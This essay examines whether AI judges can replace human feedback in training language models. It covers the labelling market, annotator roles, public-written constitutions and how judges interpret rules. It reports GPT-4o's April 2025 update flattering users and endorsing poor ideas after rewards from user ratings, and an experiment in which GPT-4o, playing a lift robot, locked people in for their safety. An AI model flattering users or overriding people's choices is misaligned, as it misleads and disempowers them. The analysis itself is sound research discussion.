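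Mercor has competitors of similar size. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 valued the company at around $29 billion, and Forbes puts Surge AI at about $24 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Surge is known for human preference data, so there is still a market for comparisons made by people.

The number of people involved depends on who is counted. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), a post announcing a $20 billion valuation, Mercor's chief executive, Foody, claims that the company's network has more than five million experts. Lora Kelley writes in a New York Times story, which appeared in Malaysia's The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. On those figures, well under 1% of the network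 is at work on a given day. The daily total is plausible, because Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion in June, and contractors would receive about $3.7 million a day if two-thirds of that went to them.

Advertised pay is high for some professions. In October 2026 recruiters offered lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A Wall Street Journal story from January, which Mint ran as *Job seekers find a new source of income*, mentions up to $250 an hour for dermatologists, $150 for poets and $45 for a video editor. But $4 million a day divided among 30,000 contractors is about $133 each, so most people work few hours, earn much less than the top rates, or both. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads summarises, and describes the work as badly paid and insecure.

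Few of the tasks that reporters describe are comparisons of two answers. Dzieza interviewed people who write rubrics, grade those rubrics, write exemplary answers, or look for requests that make a model fail. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, apparently a Spanish version of a Bloomberg feature by Tom Foster, follows Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. Kozak's team of 40 writes instructions for invented cases. In one case, the model has to write the developmental history of a pupil who needs a special education plan, using notes from interviews with the parents and the child, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds more information for training. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week of this work as from 40 hours with real families.

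Suppose a lawyer paid $400 an hour takes an hour to write one rubric. By Lambert's estimates, the rubric costs at least 40 times as much as an ordinary human comparison. If an AI judge then uses it to grade 1,000 answers, the human cost is $0.40 per answer, plus the small cost of the judge. Developers can therefore pay experts far more than they paid crowdworkers and still spend less on human work for each answer they train on.

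Foody argues that demand for this work will grow as models improve, because no model has by itself the knowledge of how professional tasks get done or how a particular company does them. The point about companies is persuasive, because an AI judge can't learn a firm's private or recent rules from public text. But Foody has an interest in the conclusion, as Mercor sells the data. Judging by its plans, Mercor itself seems less certain about labelling. It bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Zhidongxi reports that some researchers expect such simulated environments to replace human feedback for some tasks. In many of these environments a program can check whether the agent completed the task, but people still have to choose the tasks and define success.

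Not all of this spending is evidence that models need human labels. Published revenue figures don't separate preference data from rubrics, test questions and simulated software. Contractors also work under non-disclosure agreements (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026), so little is known about which data ends up in which model. Lambert, who has bought such data himself, thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on datasets they never use in a final model, and he considers this a normal cost of the business. A laboratory that fears falling behind may keep buying without knowing whether the data helps. But these buyers could have their own models label everything for a small fraction of the price, and they can run private experiments that outsiders can't. Their continued spending is therefore moderate evidence that human judgement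 still adds something, at least in specialist work.

Some of the human feedback developers buy may come from AI. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some of them doing it. A developer who pays for human labels to correct an AI judge gets little for the money if another AI model wrote them. Worse, checking the judge against those labels would make it look more accurate than it is.

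### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also get a large amount of free human feedback from the people who use their products. In April 2025 this feedback helped make GPT-4o worse. OpenAI released an update to the model on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users found that it flattered them, endorsed poor ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

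A signal like this can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 less than a frank one under the main reward, but 1 more under user ratings. If the developer gives the ratings a weight of 0.3, the frank reply still wins by 0.2. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.1, and training pushes the model toward flattery on every prompt of that kind. Collecting more ratings from the same users would not fix this, because they would show the same preference.

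The episode is good evidence that human feedback can mislead, but it isn't a clean test of human preference data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not measure how much each contributed. Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that trained annotators make. Users rate a single reply to their own message, without instructions, and often have a stake in being told they are right. Lambert mentions that John Schulman, one of the main developers of RLHF at OpenAI, has asked whether paid labellers who write a prompt should also judge the answers, since they may reward agreement. Having someone else judge would reduce the problem but make long conversations harder to collect.

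An AI judge might not have prevented the failure either, since flattery also swayed the strong judges that Zhou and colleagues tested. A judge with an explicit rule against flattery would probably have done better, and OpenAI already had such a rule in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. But none of the checks that decided whether to release an update tested for sycophancy.

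Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement over the testers' and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would in future let such concerns block a release, even when the measurements look good.

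## Whether human labels are measurements or decisions

An accuracy figure measures how well an AI judge matches human labels, but it settles whether the judge can replace them only if matching them is all that matters. Some labels are measurements, which a more accurate instrument can replace. Others may be decisions that somebody was entitled to make. An AI judge might not be able to replace those even if it predicted them perfectly, just as a perfect election forecast doesn't elect anyone.

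Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto develops this distinction in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. He describes three roles annotators can play and finds that developers rarely say which one they intend.

### Three things a label can be

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the law should allow assisted dying. Answer 1 sets out the main arguments on each side and takes no position. Answer 2 also sets out both sides but concludes that the law should allow it. An annotator picks answer 1.

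On the extension model, the annotator stands in for the developer. The developer has a view on how its assistant should handle such questions but no time to inspect every pair of responses, so it pays people to answer as its own staff would. Staff who disagree with a label can overrule it. An AI judge that faithfully applies the developer's view can therefore replace the annotator, and the developer can test the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of staff on a sample of pairs.

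On the evidence model, the annotator may know something the developer doesn't. A label can be evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether answer 2 misreports what happened in countries that legalised assisted dying. It can also be evidence about people, such as how many would object to an assistant taking sides. In both cases, the label is valuable only for its accuracy, so a more accurate predictor can replace it. If a judge correctly predicts that 62% of the public would prefer answer 1, the developer learns what a survey would have shown.

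On the authority model, the annotators' choice binds the developer because of who the annotators are, even if the developer thinks they chose badly. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its members might decide that an assistant used by millions of people should not take sides on assisted dying, and the developer would then have to train it that way.

If human labels are decisions, correctly predicting what people would choose does not replace letting them choose. Suppose an AI judge predicts that 62% of people will prefer answer 1, and a later vote gives exactly 62%. A developer who relied on the prediction did what people wanted, but people had no power to require it. If the developer had disliked the prediction, it could have rewritten the judge's prompt or used another judge. Voters can also hear arguments and change their minds before voting, which a prediction based on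 their present views doesn't account for.

How a developer should treat disagreement also depends on the role annotators play. If they stand in for the company and split 70 to 30, the minority labels are probably mistakes, and a majority vote will do. If their labels are evidence about public opinion, the split is the result, and a majority vote would discard it. If the annotators have authority, the developer needs a fair rule for settling disputes, which may or may not be majority rule. Agreement among annotators is a common test of label quality, but it makes little sense in the last two cases because a representative group ought to disagree.

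Coyne recommends choosing a model of annotation for each kind of question instead of one for the whole system. A company may decide for itself whether its product sounds excited or neutral. Whether a medication dose is correct and whether a community finds a word offensive are matters for evidence. He reserves authority for questions such as whether an assistant should take a stance on a political controversy or refuse to discuss it.

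### Whether paid annotators have authority

Coyne suggests that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. Developers seldom meet either condition when they buy labels. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic chose the crowdworkers for its early dialogue data mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. Coyne interprets OpenAI's project as extension and Anthropic's mostly as evidence.

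Replacing such annotators with an AI judge therefore takes no power away from the public. This seriously weakens the argument from authority as a defense of current human labels. The argument supports a different kind of human input, which developers have rarely collected.

Annotators may also have no settled preference to express. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same people gave very different ratings to near-identical items. This is plainly a defect under the evidence model, but less clearly one under the authority model, since elections count the votes of people who made up their minds in the polling booth. But voters usually have weeks to think and can reverse their decision at the next election, while an annotator working through hundreds of pairs has neither advantage. If labels are to count as decisions, developers probably need to collect far fewer of them and give annotators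 more time for each.

A critic could also say that people can't have independent authority over a company that recruits, instructs and pays them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then leave them alone, and that a company could do the same. This reply works only if the company does leave the labelers alone. Otherwise it can keep control while claiming that the public decided, and shift the blame for harm onto people who had no power to prevent it.

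### Letting the public write the principles

If exercising authority means making a few considered decisions, people might do it better by writing the constitution and leaving the comparisons to an AI judge. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a joint project between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

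Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", starting with 21 that the researchers wrote. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that no constitution could fulfil, which left 275.

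To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into groups by how they voted and scored each statement $s$ by

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

which multiplies together the probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ agrees. The method found two groups. If 90% of one and 85% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.77. If 98% of one and 60% of the other support it, it scores 0.59. Statements needed about 0.72 to enter the constitution, so the second would fail, even if the first group made up 70% of participants and overall support was 87%.

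The researchers then turned each surviving statement into an instruction to the judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. The experiment therefore changed who wrote the principles but kept the remaining human preference data.

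About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models scored within half a point of each other on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human comparisons showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant gap in harmlessness, equivalent to a 53% win rate. The paper labels the harmlessness scores inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

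The public model's answers to survey questions about politics resembled those of every US political group less than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality. A developer who had predicted the public's political opinions and trained a model to match them would have built something different from what these participants asked for, because predicting what people think about a subject such as assisted dying doesn't show how they want an assistant to discuss it.

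The project is less convincing as an exercise of public authority. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They also decided which statements to remove and how to merge similar ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula softens this by letting a large group block a statement it dislikes, but no group can secure a principle that only its members want. With only two groups, smaller minorities also had little power to block statements.

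OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a second attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to at least five prompts, which OpenAI chose because the best behaviour was debatable. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. After internal review, it adopted some, deferred some and set the rest aside. It did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.

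*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from research on citizen participation between consulting people and giving them power that binds the organisation. A developer should say which it is doing. OpenAI consulted its participants but kept the power to decide. The published method for Anthropic's project likewise does not require the company to use the result in its products.

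For nationally run models, Beltoft and colleagues propose going further. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Contested provisions, which might well include a rule on assisted dying, would keep their minority wording beside the main wording, with equal standing. In their simulations, the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. Simulations like these are weak evidence about real politics, though. As its designers acknowledge, the proposal also can't avoid the problem that somebody must set up the process before anyone has authority to do so.

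### How judges apply a written rule

People who write principles control a model only if the judge applies the principles as they meant them. The public constitution includes a principle based on Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 all three of Asimov's laws and asked it to play a robot running a lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety, which few people who vote for such a principle would expect.

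He and colleagues also measured how often judges differ. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and had five open models decide whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Even infrequent disagreement by each judge can produce this result. If each of the five independently departed from a shared reading 13% of the time, about half of the conversations would contain a dissent. For several rules, however, the share exceeded 85%, which would require each judge to depart about a third of the time. One of these rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is hard to say how an ordinary answer would do that.

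Stronger models also disagree with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model judged whether responses were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and any two models agreed about 70% of the time. Agreement on everyday prompts is probably higher, because the researchers wrote these prompts to force a choice between two good values, but the public's authority matters most on contested prompts.

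Some of this disagreement is noise. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) reports that when two models thought a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. A single model agreed with itself only about 81% of the time. So roughly 20 of the 27 points of disagreement between models would remain even if the developer always used the same model as judge. The other seven or so probably reflect different readings of the same words.

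A list of principles also leaves open what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues kept the list fixed and compared two ways of using it: a model either read the whole list and chose an answer, or applied each principle separately and took the majority answer. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, or 78% after the researchers rewrote the principles to be clearer.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, show how judges choose between conflicting principles. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had GPT-4o decide which answer each of the 21 starting statements from the Collective Constitutional AI project favoured. These principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. When principles conflicted on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the human labels most often matched those about rejecting conspiracy theories,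 avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly gave priority to supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. If the public adopts all 21 principles without ranking them, the choice of judge decides which ones take priority when they conflict.

Even where no principle pointed the other way, 29% of the human labels in Anthropic's data went against the principles. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which seems too harsh because the annotators had never seen the principles, GPT-4o decided what the principles implied, and by other estimates about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are mistakes anyway. Still, the comparison suggests that a constitution can't recover the standard behind a set of human labels unless somebody checks the constitution against those labels.

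*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes from these results that the principles a developer writes down can differ significantly from those it enforces. Legal systems narrow this gap with precedent, appeals and agreed methods of interpretation. He et al. borrowed methods of interpretation, telling judges to read a rule narrowly, for example, or according to its purpose. This generally made the judges more consistent, as did rewriting ambiguous rules. But five judges can agree on a reading that the public never intended. To check for this, a developer has to take some of the verdicts back to the people who adopted the rule. Human comparisons are then needed again, this time as rulings on what a principle means.

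### Which versions of the claim survive

The table applies the three models to the three versions of the replacement claim. It splits the evidence model in two because facts about the world and facts about people give different results.

| What a label is | No new human labels for a project | No human labels behind the judge | No human judgement even in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | Survives | Survives if staff can write down what they want | Fails |
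| Evidence about the world | Survives | Survives | Survives where a program or a measured outcome can check |
| Evidence about what people think | Survives while opinions hold steady | Possible for widely shared views | Fails |
| Decision by the people affected | Survives only for applying their decisions | Survives only for applying their decisions | Fails |

Only a company's staff can say whether an AI judge does what they want, and only the public can confirm a claim about public opinion. A group with authority must be able to see what the judge does in its name and overrule it. Factual labels are different, because a proof checker or a patient's recovery can show that a label is wrong without anyone giving an opinion.

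Defenders of replacement have a strong answer to the argument from authority, which is that people can delegate. A law has authority even though voters leave officials to apply it, and voters can change it if they dislike the results. An AI judge could likewise apply principles that anyone can read, whereas thousands of anonymous annotators apply standards that nobody wrote down. People could also authorise a model to predict their choices, as a shareholder appoints a proxy to vote, and its predictions would then count as their choices.

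This answer works against the demand for human labels in bulk. If a representative group has adopted the principles and ruled on a few hundred disputed cases, another 100,000 comparisons would seem to add little, if any, authority. But delegation also depends on supervision. Shareholders, for example, can learn how a proxy voted and appoint another one. People who delegate to an AI judge would likewise need to see a fair sample of its verdicts and be able to reverse them, and the developer would have to accept the reversals. The defence therefore depends on human checking, which the third version of the claim removes.

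Someone who wants to drop that too has to reject the authority model and argue that a company may decide how its own product talks, since users who object can go elsewhere. This is reasonable for tone and style. It is less persuasive for political questions when millions of people consult the assistant, especially if the alternatives come from a few companies with similar models. Even if the company is entitled to decide, its staff still have to check some of the judge's verdicts to know whether they match the company's decision.
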